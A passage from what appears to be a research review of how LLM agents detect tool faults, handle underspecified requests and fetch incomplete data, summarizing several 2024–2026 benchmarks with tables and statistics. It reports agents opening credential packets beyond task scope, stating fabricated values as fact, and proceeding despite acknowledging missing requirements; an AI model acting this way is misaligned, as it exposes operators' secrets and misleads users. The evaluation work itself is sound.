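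Recovery is harder to interpret because even clean runs often differ from one another. Agreement between clean runs ranged from 84.4% for the Claude instruct model to 41.7% for three of the others. Recovery after a timeout was less than 4 percentage points below the overall agreement rate for clean runs, a difference that could be due to chance. Only the missing tool clearly lowered recovery.

Altered values barely changed the end state, even though agents missed 41% of them. This result may understate the effect of the misses, because Kraishan's measure compares the final state of the environment. An agent that reads a false fuel level and reports it to the user leaves that state unchanged, so a test that checks only the database would miss the false report.

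Agents recovered in 55.6% of the trials in which they noticed a problem and in 55.7% of those in which they didn't. These figures combine all types of fault, and altered values were the hardest to notice but among the easiest to recover from. Within the same type of fault, the odds of recovery were 1.51 times as high when the agent had noticed. Adjusting for differences between models lowered the ratio to 1.29, which could be due to chance.

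Kraishan also compared each reasoning model with the instruct model from its family on the same task and fault. These are the differences in percentage points, where a negative number means the reasoning model did worse.

| Outcome | Claude | DeepSeek | Qwen | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | −6.2 | −4.0 | −16.6 | −9.3 |
| Changed plan | +4.3 | +8.7 | +17.8 | +10.4 |
| Recovery | −1.9 | −3.2 | −2.5 | −2.4 |

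Reasoning models noticed less often but changed their next action more often, and their recovery was about the same. Both differences are statistically clear when the models are pooled, but Qwen accounts for much of each. The difference in noticing could be chance for DeepSeek and disappears for Claude under another reasonable analysis. DeepSeek's reasoning model sometimes wrote its tool calls as ordinary text, so those calls never ran.

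The lower rate of noticing could also arise because an agent that doubts a value without writing so counts as not having noticed. If the judge didn't read the text of the reasoning phase, a model that settled its doubts there would score lower than one that stated them in its reply. Agents may also have held back remarks because the instructions told them to keep working toward the goal if a tool behaved unexpectedly. Trials stopped after 15 tool calls, and 27% reached that limit, so some agents may have run out of steps before they could recover.

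### Why did a warning help in one study and not in another?

In the 480 extra trials, Kraishan added an instruction for the agent to check briefly, after every call, whether the result was what it expected. This made no measurable difference. The rate of noticing rose by 0.6 points for the instruct model and 2.5 points for the reasoning model, but both increases could be due to chance. The rate for altered values fell from 60.6% to 59.6%.

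An earlier experiment had found the opposite. Sun, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Tools Fail*, gave models arithmetic problems such as 9 × (20 + 7) together with the output of a broken calculator. The output had a wrong digit, the wrong sign or the wrong order of magnitude. Models often copied it and made up a justification, even for problems they could solve unaided. Sun and colleagues then added a disclaimer that the tool could be wrong and asked the model to verify its output. With step-by-step reasoning, this changed the share of correct answers as follows:

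| Model | No warning | Disclaimer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 46% | 81% |
| GPT-4 | 86% | 89% |
| Command-R | 29% | 42% |
| Command-R+ | 60% | 84% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 93% | 95% |

Kraishan points to the difference in task, since Sun and colleagues' models judged a single output on request, while an agent has to spot the anomaly while carrying out a plan. The outputs can differ too, because a model can check a calculator's answer by doing the sum itself, but it can't work out a car's fuel level or a customer's order status. It can only compare such a value with other things it has read.

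The instructions also differed. Sun and colleagues told the model that the tool makes mistakes, whereas Kraishan only asked the model to check. Their gains were also small for the two models that already did well.

Some of the improvement may have come from the models rejecting more outputs in general, whether or not they were correct. In a second experiment, Sun and colleagues mixed 300 false outputs with 300 correct ones and asked the models only to accept or reject each. The warnings made the two smaller models, GPT-3.5 and Command-R, reject many correct outputs.

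A warning can help an agent notice errors even in a job with several steps. Zhang and colleagues told three models to treat every tool result as potentially unreliable and, before using it, to take an extra step to consider whether it needed verification. All three noticed more errors and called the source again more often. GLM-5.2's rate of repeat calls more than tripled, from a low base. Success rose only modestly, and not at all for Claude Opus 4.8. Kraishan's null result therefore applies only to one sentence in the prompts of two models, and a separate step for checking may work better. As with ToolMaze's warning, though, we don't know how often the extra step made agents doubt correct values, because Zhang and colleagues reported this comparison only for false ones.

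### Combining hits and false alarms

An agent that complains about every return notices every defect. To account for this, signal detection theory combines two rates: the hit rate *H*, which is how often the agent reports a problem when there is one, and the false-alarm rate *F*. The measure of how well it tells faulty returns from sound ones is

d′ = z(*H*) − z(*F*),

where z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. An agent that complains equally often about faulty and sound returns has a d′ of 0.

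Kraishan doesn't calculate d′, so the values below are new arithmetic from the pooled rates.

| Fault | *H* | z(*H*) | *F* | z(*F*) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | 58.8% | 0.22 | 26.8% | −0.62 | 0.84 |
| Visible | 91.3% | 1.36 | 26.8% | −0.62 | 1.98 |

Under the theory's assumptions, an agent that saw one faulty and one sound return side by side would pick out the faulty one 72% of the time if its d′ were 0.84, and 92% of the time if its d′ were 1.98. The false-alarm rate strongly affects d′. A hypothetical agent that noticed the same 58.8% of silent faults but raised false alarms only 5% of the time would have a d′ of 1.87, nearly as high as the real agents' figure for visible faults.

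These values are rough. Across Kraishan's confidence intervals for the two rates, d′ for silent faults ranges from 0.24 to 1.48. The judge also read clean trials at their midpoint, but the silent faults came early, and agents may complain more at some stages of a task than at others.

Pooling also hides differences between models. Suppose one model flags problems often, with 97.7% hits and 50% false alarms, and another flags them rarely, with 50% hits and 2.3% false alarms. Each has a d′ of 2. Pooled, they have 73.9% hits and 26.1% false alarms, which gives a d′ of only 1.28. Kraishan has released the scored trials, so readers can calculate d′ for each model.

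### When is a question worth asking?

Noticing a gap doesn't settle whether the agent should ask about it. Suppose that the agent's best guess is wrong with probability *p*, that acting on a wrong guess costs *C*, and that a question costs *q* in the user's time and delay. If the answer would remove the error, the agent should ask when

*p* × *C* > *q*.

Suppose the customer asks for a refund on "the lamp" but has bought two, and the agent estimates an 80% chance that they mean the newer one. Correcting a wrong refund costs the shop $30, and asking a question costs $2. Guessing has an expected cost of 0.2 × $30 = $6, so the agent should ask. If the shop has received only the newer lamp back, the chance of error may be 2%. Guessing then has an expected cost of $0.60, so the agent should go ahead. The break-even error probability is $2 / $30, or 6.7%. For an action that would cost $400 to undo,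 such as cancelling the wrong flight, it is 0.5%.

Some risk of error may remain after the customer answers, because customers make mistakes too. If asking lowers the chance of the wrong lamp from 20% to only 5%, the question is worth $4.50 for the 15-point reduction. The same comparison applies to an extra lookup, which usually costs less than a question.

Some defects aren't worth asking about. Similarly, Sun and colleagues say that an agent needs to intervene in a tool error only if the error is large enough to harm the final task. If a robot has to fetch a tomato, an object detector that labels the tomato as an apple is a serious problem, but a wrong label on the bread isn't.

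A test has to penalize the agent's questions as well as its errors. Suppose an agent receives 100 requests, of which 80 are clear and 20 are ambiguous. If it guesses on an ambiguous request, it has a 50% chance of being wrong, and each error costs $30.

| Agent | Cost of errors | Total if a question costs $2 | Total if a question costs $4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always asks | $0 | $200 | $400 |
| Asks only about ambiguous requests | $0 | $40 | $80 |
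| Never asks | $300 | $300 | $300 |

Counting only errors gives the same perfect score to an agent that always asks and one that asks only when it should. If each question costs $4, always asking is worse than never asking. That ranking depends on the prices, so the tester should set them before running the test. The chance of error is easier to establish, because the tester can run the agent with no way to ask and count its wrong guesses.

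### Surprise in the model's probabilities

An agent may register a defect without writing anything about it. Xu and colleagues looked for signs of this in the probabilities that a language model assigns to a tool return. S₀ is the surprisal per token from the previous section, which takes into account only the tool's schema. Xu and colleagues also calculated a second score, S₁, and the gap between the two:

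S₁(x) = −(1/n) log P(x | schema and everything earlier in the task)

G(x) = S₁(x) − S₀(x)

S₁ also takes into account the shop's policy, the user's messages and all earlier calls and returns. The gap G is the difference this context makes. A clean order record repeats names and numbers that the model has already read, so the context should make the record easier to predict and G should be negative. G was negative for all 53 clean records.

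A contradiction should move G closer to zero. Suppose S₀ is 0.8 and S₁ is 0.2 for a clean record, so G is −0.6. A false payment identifier that looks as valid as the true one leaves S₀ at 0.8. But it contradicts an earlier return, so S₁ might rise to 0.3 and G to −0.5.

Xu and colleagues compared each false record with its clean version. With a false payment identifier, G rose in 30 of 37 cases. All 30 were among the 31 cases where the true identifier had appeared earlier in the task. In the other six, the agent had not yet looked up the customer's details. With a false order status, G rose in 26 of 46 cases, about what chance would produce. Nothing in the earlier text stated the true status in the same form, so the model would have had to infer it from what the customer had described or from the shop's policy. G thus detected values that clashed with earlier text but mostly failed to detect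 errors that took reasoning to find.

High surprisal doesn't show that the agent noticed the error. Xu and colleagues also calculated how likely the model was to choose each of 17 next actions. The false payment identifier usually raised G but never changed the most likely action. The false status changed it in 6 of the 20 cases where the model had not already been nearly certain of its next step. When they followed the task for several more steps, the false status changed the most likely action 15 times. Nine of these changes were to an action that alters the database, and none were to one that reads the records again. After an error message, by contrast, 16 of 28 changes were to a tool that rereads the records.

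The method needs access to the model's probabilities. It also compares each return with a clean copy, which a tester has but a working agent doesn't. Xu and colleagues tested only one small model. They made it follow the reference solution at every step, so their results show what it was inclined to do next, but not whether it would have finished the task.

### How reliable are the judges?

Most tests rely on a language model to decide whether an agent noticed, so the results depend on how well that judge agrees with people. Raw agreement can mislead here. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that would arise by chance:

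κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with images, shows why correcting for chance matters. One of its judges looked for failures by the simulated user and agreed with a human on 77 of 100 runs, but kappa was only 0.14. The human had passed 90 of the runs, so a judge that passed everything would have agreed on 90, with a kappa of 0. A test of noticing can have the same problem if most of its runs contain visible faults, because nearly every label will then be "noticed".

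Kraishan first asked the judge to distinguish agents that ignored an anomaly, acknowledged it or explained it away. Kappa between the judge's labels and one author's was 0.47, and in most disagreements the author labelled the response as acknowledgement while the judge labelled it as explaining away. Kraishan therefore reduced the question to whether the agent treated the return as a problem. On 92 trials, agreement rose to 85.9% and kappa to 0.69. That is enough to support a 33-point gap between faults, but perhaps not a 4-point gap between two models. Random labelling mistakes also pull both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate toward 50%, which makes d′ too small.

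Zhang and colleagues recruited six people and had three of them label each of 100 runs. The automatic label for noticing matched the majority in 87 runs, with a kappa of 0.74. The people agreed less with one another, with a kappa of 0.57 on a version of the measure for several raters, so the question itself is part of the difficulty. Success was harder to judge than noticing. The people accepted 89 of the 100 answers and the automatic judge accepted only 69, for a kappa of 0.32, mainly because the judge required evidence for every important claim. The success rates in *RITE* may therefore be too low, although the same strict judge scored both the correct and the false versions.

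The studies also define noticing differently. Kraishan counts an agent as noticing a problem if it mentions the problem, even if it then does nothing about it. Zhang and colleagues also require the agent to take a step to put things right. This probably explains part of the gap between their results. Kraishan reports 58.8% for silent faults and 91.3% for visible ones, while Zhang and colleagues report 20.8% to 33.6% and 46.8% to 59.4%, respectively. The tasks and models differ too, so we can't tell from these figures whether newer models notice less.

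Judges do much worse when they have to find the problem themselves. Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing with Insights*, planted failures in 303 agent transcripts and asked GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 to find the step that had gone wrong and choose the type of failure from ten options. The models found the exact step in 2–4% of transcripts and the right type in 18–21%. A method that broke the transcript into structured steps and checked for each type separately raised these figures to 28–31% and 42–46%.

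Some of these errors depend on how the faulty step is defined. An older dataset that Bi and colleagues also used generally marks the first mistake, while their method picks the mistake that best explains the failure, and that mistake can come several steps later. A tester who planted the defect avoids this problem, because the log shows where the defect entered the context. The judge can then read the return that contained it and what the agent did next, and answer a single question about them.

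## What do agents do when the request leaves out something they need?

A user who delegates a task can forget to say what result they want, which file to use or what the agent must leave alone. Such a gap produces no error message, so the agent has to notice it before it can decide whether to look for the missing fact, ask the user, guess or stop.

### What each kind of gap does to a task

*AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of different gaps on the same 48 tasks, which include setting directory permissions, transcribing audio and finding a meeting time. Each task has a full version and six degraded ones, in which the goal, context or constraints are ambiguous or missing. "Context" here means only working details, such as which source is authoritative and where to submit the result.

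In one task, the full request tells the agent to count the lines in a file and submit the number. The version with an ambiguous goal asks for "a suitable summary" of the file. The version with a missing goal names the file and lists what the agent must not open, but leaves out what the agent should do.

Five models did every version three times in each of four harnesses, for a total of 48 × 7 × 5 × 4 × 3 = 20,160 runs. A program checked whether the agent completed the task, by producing the required output and taking the required steps, and whether it followed the restrictions in the full version, including any that the degraded version left out. A run had to pass both checks to count as a success.

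| Version | Completed | Complied | Succeeded | Asked a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 13.2% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 31.8% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 11.7% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 15.6% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 5.8% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 4.9% |

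When the goal was missing, most runs ended with the work unfinished and no restriction broken. An unfinished run is not always a failure, because nobody answered the agents' questions and an agent that asked and waited was counted as not finishing. How often agents asked is therefore a better measure here. They asked in 31.8% of the runs with a missing goal, and in the rest they guessed or stopped without asking. They asked less than half as often when the goal was vague, probably because a vague goal still gives them something to do.

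When the context was unclear, agents searched, using about 62% more tokens than on the full versions, averaged over the two context conditions. Searching is reasonable here. In a sales-report task, for example, the version with missing context leaves out which source is authoritative, but the agent can still tell from a tool's name that it reads the primary data.

Some context failures may come from the checker, which requires prescribed steps as well as correct output. In a task about access logs, GPT-5.6 Sol submitted a report that passed the output checks, but the run failed because the agent had not listed its tools first and had opened a preview dashboard. The full sales request tells the agent to list its tools, but the degraded versions drop that line. If the checker still requires the step, an agent can fail for skipping it even though the request didn't mention it.

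### Is an agent at fault for breaking a rule it was never told?

When the constraints were missing, agents completed 77.5% of the runs, slightly more than with full information. None of the runs succeeded, because every completed run broke a constraint. This result depends on judging agents by constraints they were never given.

The meeting task shows what the agents read. The full request forbids opening protected profiles and validation packets, and the tool descriptions warn that these contain account details and credentials the task doesn't need. The version with missing constraints removes the ban and the warnings. It also adds a sentence telling the agent to use any readiness or validation material that appears useful, so an agent that opens a validation packet is following its instructions.

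The gap leaves no sign for a careful agent to act on, and the added sentence is misleading, which is a strong reason not to blame the agent. All 20 combinations of model and harness scored zero, so the measure can't separate careful agents from careless ones.

On the other side, exposing the operator's credentials to the agent does the same harm whether or not anyone had forbidden it. Some limits also apply without being stated. In a task that required the agent to create a storage bucket, GLM-5.3 read an account profile and a packet of root credentials. A human contractor who did this could hardly defend it by saying that no rule forbade it. UnderSpecBench, a benchmark of unclear instructions for running software systems, likewise counts actions outside the intended scope.

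The zero is therefore a fair measure of the risk to an operator who forgets to state a restriction, but it doesn't measure the agent's judgement well. A better test of judgement would delete the rule, leave the tool descriptions accurate and not invite the agent to look around.

The version with ambiguous constraints is somewhat fairer because it gives the agent a reason to ask. It still forbids "clearly credential-bearing or secret material", but the tool descriptions present the packet as part of the submission, and the agent can't tell from them that it contains credentials. Compliance was 46.6%, and agents asked in only 5.8% of runs.

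Stating the rule has a much clearer effect. Huang and colleagues looked more closely at GLM-5.3 in the Codex harness, on 33 tasks where the restricted tools were available in every version. Sensitive data reached the agent in 0 of 99 runs when the full request clearly forbade access to it, 56 of 99 when the ban was vague, and 98 of 99 when the ban was missing.

### Rankings change, and so does the habit of asking

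The models that did best with full requests did worst with degraded ones. This table averages each model's results over the four harnesses. The last column estimates each model's success if somebody had answered its questions.

| Model | Success, full | Success, degraded | Asked, degraded | Estimated success with answers, degraded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.9% | 17.0% | 13.2% | 26.5% |
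| GPT-5.6 Luna | 82.5% | 13.6% | 6.8% | 18.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 81.9% | 24.8% | 15.9% | 35.5% |
| GLM-5.3 | 68.9% | 23.7% | 15.0% | 32.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 65.5% | 19.5% | 18.2% | 30.1% |

The top three models are within two points of one another on the full versions, so their order there means little. The larger change is that GLM-5.3 trails GPT-5.6 Sol by 15 points with full information but leads by almost 7 when some is missing. Unanswered questions don't explain this reversal, because the GPT models asked fewer questions than the others, and crediting every model for its questions doesn't change the order on degraded tasks.

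How often a model asks also depends on the harness, and the effect differs between models. DeepSeek-V4 Pro asked in 47.3% of degraded runs in the NullClaw harness and 3.0% in OpenClaw, while GPT-5.6 Sol asked less often in NullClaw (10.5%) than in OpenClaw (19.4%). Switching from OpenClaw to NullClaw raised DeepSeek-V4 Pro's success by 8.6 points and lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's by 8.1. A statement that a model "rarely asks" is therefore incomplete without the harness. The settings may also have discouraged questions. Codex, for example, ran in non-interactive mode.

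To estimate what answers would have been worth, Huang and colleagues took each run that contained a question and replaced its result with the same system's average on the full version of that task. Let *C* be 1 if the run contains a question and 0 if not, *J* the run's actual success, and *F* the average success on the full version. The estimated success of the run is

*J*′ = (1 − *C*) × *J* + *C* × *F*.

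When the goal was missing, 31.8% of runs contained a question, and 95.2% of those runs failed. The same systems succeeded 80.3% of the time on the full versions of the tasks. If the questions had been answered and the failed runs had then succeeded at that rate, overall success would have risen by about 24 points (0.318 × 0.952 × 0.803), from 12.5% to 36.6%. When constraints were missing, the same calculation gives a gain of only 3.2 points, because few runs contained a question.

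The estimate assumes that one question brings back all the missing information and that the agent then works as if it had had it from the start. It also doesn't count any restrictions that the agent broke before asking. The true gain from the questions that agents did ask is therefore probably smaller than estimated. Agents might also ask more often if someone replied, but the method can't measure that.

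### What happens when somebody answers?

*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) turns existing agent tasks into incomplete ones in three steps and gives agents a user who replies.

First, a language model splits the request into pieces of information and gives each piece two scores of 0, 0.5 or 1. Criticality is how likely the task is to fail without the piece, and guessability is how easily the agent could infer it. The priority for removal is

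priority = criticality × (1 − guessability).

A file name that is vital (1) but half guessable (0.5) scores 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5. The method then deletes one or two pieces of information or replaces them with vague wording such as "the file". Pu and colleagues found that vague wording can be harder for agents than deletion, because they confidently assume the wrong thing when a deletion might have alerted them to the gap.

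The last step is to run agents on the resulting variant to find out whether the missing information matters. If every attempt fails, the variant is outcome-critical. If some succeed and the attempts end in different states, it is divergent. If all reach the same successful state, it is benign. A deletion can also create a different but complete task. For example, "Find all users aged 18 to 34" becomes "find all users", which the agents reliably do. A language model looks for such cases so they can be discarded.

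Sorting variants by results doesn't rely on anyone's intuition about what an agent needs, but luck can affect how a variant is classified. If an agent guesses right 30% of the time, it will fail three attempts in a row in 34% of cases (0.7³), and the variant will look outcome-critical. The final set has 285 variants: 121 outcome-critical, 94 divergent and 70 benign. Pu and colleagues aimed for a particular mix, so the average drop in performance partly reflects that choice and doesn't show how often missing information matters in practice.

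The agents could ask questions through a tool named ask_user. A language model with access to the original request answered questions about the deleted pieces and, for any other question, told the agent to use its best judgement. These results cover 100 variants of tasks from MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of tool use. The score is the share of variants on which at least one of three attempts succeeded.

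| Model | Full request | Incomplete | Incomplete, can ask | Gain (points) | Attempts with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 31 | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 46% | 72% | 26 | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 32 | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 32 | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 21 | 50% |

Another table in the paper lists Gemini 3 Pro's gain as 31 points. Newer models from the same developers have replaced all five models, so these figures describe agents at the start of 2026.

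By asking questions, these agents recovered between two-fifths and two-thirds of the loss caused by incomplete requests. This suggests that AM-Bench's estimates are too generous, because the agents still did worse after getting an answer than they would have with a complete request. Part of the problem was how they asked. A language-model judge found that their most common fault was packing several questions into one.

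The gains were smaller elsewhere. On simulated office work from TheAgentCompany, they ranged from 4.2 to 7.1 points. On code repairs from SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.2 asked questions in 81% of attempts and gained 22 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% and gained nothing, though it had the best score without the tool. Gemini 3 Flash never asked, yet its score for partial progress was 7 points higher when the tool was available. Gains of that size can evidently occur without any questions, so the small gains on office work may be noise.

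Pu and colleagues also varied how Claude Sonnet 4.5's instructions described the user. This changed the number of questions over 300 attempts and the gain in partial progress:

| User | Questions | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Busy executive, interrupt only to prevent a factual failure | 124 | 16.7 |
| No description | 186 | 23.3 |
| Working on other tasks but available | 241 | 23.8 |
| Supervisor waiting to answer | 266 | 25.6 |

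The first 124 questions added an average of 0.13 points each. The next 62 added 0.11 each, and the last 80, between no description and the waiting supervisor, added only 0.03 each. Each row is a single experiment, so the differences are approximate, but they are consistent with an agent that asks its most useful questions first. The last 80 are worth asking if the expected harm from an error exceeds the burden of asking, but Pu and colleagues did not quantify that burden.

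### Penalising needless questions and missed ones

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) penalises both kinds of mistake with a score called Ask-F1. It combines precision, the share of the agent's questions that address a real gap, with recall, the share of gaps that the agent asks about. The usual formula for combining them is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose a task has four gaps. An agent that asks 20 questions and covers all four has 100% recall but 20% precision, which gives an F1 of 33%. An agent that asks three questions, each about a different gap, has an F1 of 86%, and one that asks nothing scores 0.

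F1 gives every gap equal weight, so a question about a file's format counts as much as one about whom to pay. It also can't credit an agent for asking nothing when the request is complete, because recall is undefined when there are no gaps.

Frontier models passed 75–89% of HiL-Bench tasks when given complete information, but only 4–24% when they had to decide whether to ask for what was missing. LHAW's benign variants show that agents can sometimes find or infer a missing fact. HiL-Bench's claim that an agent that succeeds without asking "got lucky" is therefore true only when the agent can't do either. Training a 32-billion-parameter model on the benchmark, using reinforcement learning that rewarded a version of Ask-F1, made it better at both asking and finishing tasks, and the improvement carried over to other domains. Poor judgement about when to ask is thus at least partly a result of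 training, and developers can change it.

Agents may also need to turn to the user when a request is infeasible or requires approval. Huang and colleagues describe AppWorld-UL, a 2026 benchmark by Chen and colleagues, as testing whether agents do this, and whether they ask for clarification, in simulated applications. Agents receive replies, but the benchmark doesn't pair each incomplete task with a complete version, as AM-Bench and LHAW do. This makes it harder to tell how much the missing information contributed to a failure.

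### Why do agents carry on without asking?

One possible reason is that the situation already suggests a next step. In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) took moments from the middle of tasks in text environments for household chores, science experiments and online shopping. They replaced the task description with "xxxx", left the record of earlier actions in place, and let the model reply with an action or a question.

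GPT-5.6 Sol acted in 81.3% of its responses in the household, 36.7% in the science environment and 94.6% in the shop. In the household, it acted 99.7% of the time when the next step was obvious, such as when it had just carried a phone to a closed safe, and 28.9% of the time when a choice was still open.

Acting without the missing information is sometimes reasonable. Somebody who knew the task chose the earlier actions, so a phone in front of a safe is evidence about the goal, and opening the safe is easy to undo. Buying something is harder to justify. Qwen3.5-Plus noted that the user's goal was not stated, reasoned that grey must have been a requirement because it had just selected grey, and bought the curtains. DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash explicitly acknowledged that requirements were missing in 920 of its 960 shop actions but went ahead every time. Another language model judged that all 920 actions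 depended on the missing details.

A request that reads "xxxx" is also rare in practice. In a more realistic second experiment, agents did whole tasks from the beginning with only part of the description damaged. In the science environment, an original request might tell the agent to put a substance in the red box if its melting point is above 150°C and in the green box if it is below. The damaged version says "the box" in both cases, so the agent can measure the melting point correctly and still not know which box to use. An agent that asked about the missing rule received the full original request.

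Each model did 150 of these science tasks under each condition:

| Model | Success, full request | Success, damaged, can ask | Success, damaged, can't ask | Never asked, when it could |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.0% | 52.0% | 35.3% | 78.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash | 83.3% | 58.7% | 48.0% | 62.7% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 76.0% | 33.3% | 36.7% | 95.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 26.7% | 18.7% | 20.7% | 61.3% |
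| Qwen3-8B | 26.7% | 18.0% | 19.3% | 45.3% |

GPT-5.6 Sol failed 62 tasks when the request was incomplete but solved them when it was complete. It could have asked for the missing information, but in 59 of the 62 it never did. In the failures that Liu and colleagues inspected, the agent ran the experiment and then picked a box without asking for the rule. This is the clearest evidence that a 2026 frontier model fails to ask even when asking carries no penalty, the answer is certain to help and there is no other way to get it.

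An agent can ask few questions and still do well, as the household tasks show. Requests in these tasks were damaged by shortening, for example, "put a kettle in the shelf" to "kettle shelf". GPT-5.6 Sol never asked a question and succeeded in 90.0% of tasks, against 94.7% with the full request. The remaining words were enough, and a question would have wasted the user's time. Liu and colleagues report that 82.2% of all damaged episodes contained no question, but this total includes both these harmless gaps and the missing sorting rule.

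The researchers suspect that training is responsible. A model trained on recorded demonstrations has to predict the recorded action, and it can often do so from the situation without using the task. When they fine-tuned seven open models on demonstrations, the models' attention to the words of the task generally fell, while attention to the current observation rose.

Attention is an indirect measure, so they also swapped in a new task for which the recorded action was wrong and counted how often the model chose that action anyway. In the household environment, Qwen3-8B did so in 0.6% of responses before fine-tuning and 14.3% afterwards. Ministral-8B's rate rose from 6.0% to 55.0%. Teaching the model to restate the task before acting did not prevent the error. In one case, Qwen3-8B wrote that two phones had to go in the safe and then put the phone in a drawer.

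Liu and colleagues then added a penalty to the training. It applies when fine-tuning narrows the gap between how well the model predicts the recorded response given the right task and how well it predicts that response given a similar but different task. The penalty raised Qwen3-8B's average success on unfamiliar kinds of task from 42.5% to 47.6%. The models were small, and nobody has shown that the same mechanism explains GPT-5.6 Sol's behaviour, but the result is consistent with HiL-Bench's finding that training can change these habits.

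### How late can a question come and still help?

An agent may discover that information is missing only after it has done some work based on a guess. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured how the value of an answer depends on when it arrives. They took 84 of LHAW's incomplete tasks and disabled the tool for asking questions, so that the results would not depend on the agent's ability to ask. They then inserted the missing information in a message from the user, after 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent of the number of actions that the same model typically needed with the full request.

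Each number is the share of model-task pairs in which the model succeeded in at least one of three attempts.

| Benchmark and gap | Never told | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Full request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, goal | 40% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 80% |
| MCP-Atlas, input | 33% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 57% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, goal | 46% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 81% | 71% | 83% |
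| SWE-Bench Pro, input | 63% | 100% | 92% | 79% | 79% | 75% | 83% |

On MCP-Atlas, information about the goal helped almost as much when the agent received it 10% of the way through a task as at the start, but most of the benefit was gone by 30%. These tasks take only 6 to 20 actions, so the 10% mark comes after the first or second action. In effect, the agent should establish the goal before it does anything else.

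The table doesn't support the general claim in the paper's abstract that an answer after the midpoint leaves the agent worse off than no answer at all. For code repairs, an answer 90% of the way through still beat no answer by 25 points for missing goals and by 12 for missing inputs. On TheAgentCompany, even agents with the full request succeeded in at most 29% of cases, and timing made no clear difference for missing goals. The samples are also small. MCP-Atlas has 18 cases for missing goals, so one case changes a result by almost 6 points. Some code repairs took only one action with the full request, so all five messages arrived at the same moment, which makes the decline look flatter than it is.

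Gulati and colleagues explain the decline by commitment. They define *C(t)* as the share of the actions up to time *t* that depend on the missing information, and propose that

value of an answer at *t* ≤ value at the start × (1 − *C(t)*),

because the agent can't undo those actions. Taken literally, this is too strict. If the very first action depends on the goal, *C* is already 1 and an answer should be worthless, yet answers at that stage restored nearly everything. Many actions commit the agent to nothing. It can read the wrong file and then read the right one, whereas an email to the wrong customer is final. The idea works better if *C* counts only actions that are costly to reverse.

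Gulati and colleagues also let three models decide when to ask, in 100 sessions per model on tasks from TheAgentCompany. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Gulati and colleagues conclude that no model asks at the best time, but they base the best time mainly on results from MCP-Atlas, and they found that timing made little difference on TheAgentCompany.

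The rates are also much lower than the 87%, 79% and 32% that Pu and colleagues measured for the same three models on the same benchmark. The models rank in the same order in both studies, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate differs by more than a factor of three. The two studies selected different tasks, and differences in set-up may account for the rest of the gap, much as the choice of harness did in AM-Bench.

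## What do agents do when the data they fetch is incomplete?

Even when a request is complete, the data an agent fetches may not be. A database query can return only half of its rows, a file can be missing, or the tool that holds the answer can be unavailable. For each gap, the agent has to work out whether the value is zero, does not exist, or exists but was not returned.

Suppose an agent has to report the June sales of a chain with four shops:

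| Shop | What the tool returned | What is true |
|---|---|---|
| North | 12,000 | It sold $12,000 |
| East | 0 | It was open and sold nothing |
| South | Blank, with the note "opens in July" | It has no June sales figure |
| West | Nothing, because the tool stopped after three rows | It sold $9,000 |

The true total is $21,000, and the average for the three open shops is $7,000. An agent that counts every gap as zero reports a total of $12,000 and an average of $3,000. An agent that leaves out every shop without a figure also reports a total of $12,000, but an average of $6,000. If the agent can't get West's figure, it should say that sales were at least $12,000 and that West is missing. An agent can also mistake East's zero for a failed lookup and delay the report. West is the hardest case because the data has no blank where its figure should be, so the agent has to know that the chain has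 four shops to notice that one is missing.

### Partial data in real files and databases

Kaynar and colleagues studied gaps in fetched data using RetryRealistic, a test environment with real file permissions, databases that run on ordinary database software, and a working local web server. Agents have eight tools to complete 30 tasks, and the minimum number of tool calls ranges from two to seven depending on the task. Each task has a known answer and a planned alternative way to reach it.

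Each fault affected the first call that matched a preset target. Four agents did each task three times under every applicable fault, for 2,100 runs in total. Claude Opus 5.5 then compared each final answer with the known answer. An answer counted as fabricated if the agent stated a wrong or unsupported value as fact, and as an honest failure if the agent reported the problem or gave no result.

| Fault | If the agent repeats the call | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
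|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | Damaged again | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Malformed output | Same corruption | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Permission denied | Always fails | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |
| Timeout | Works half the time | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Network error | Works half the time | 58.3% | 13.9% | 27.8% |
| Login required | Always fails | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% |
| Program exits with an error | Always fails | 55.6% | 11.1% | 33.3% |
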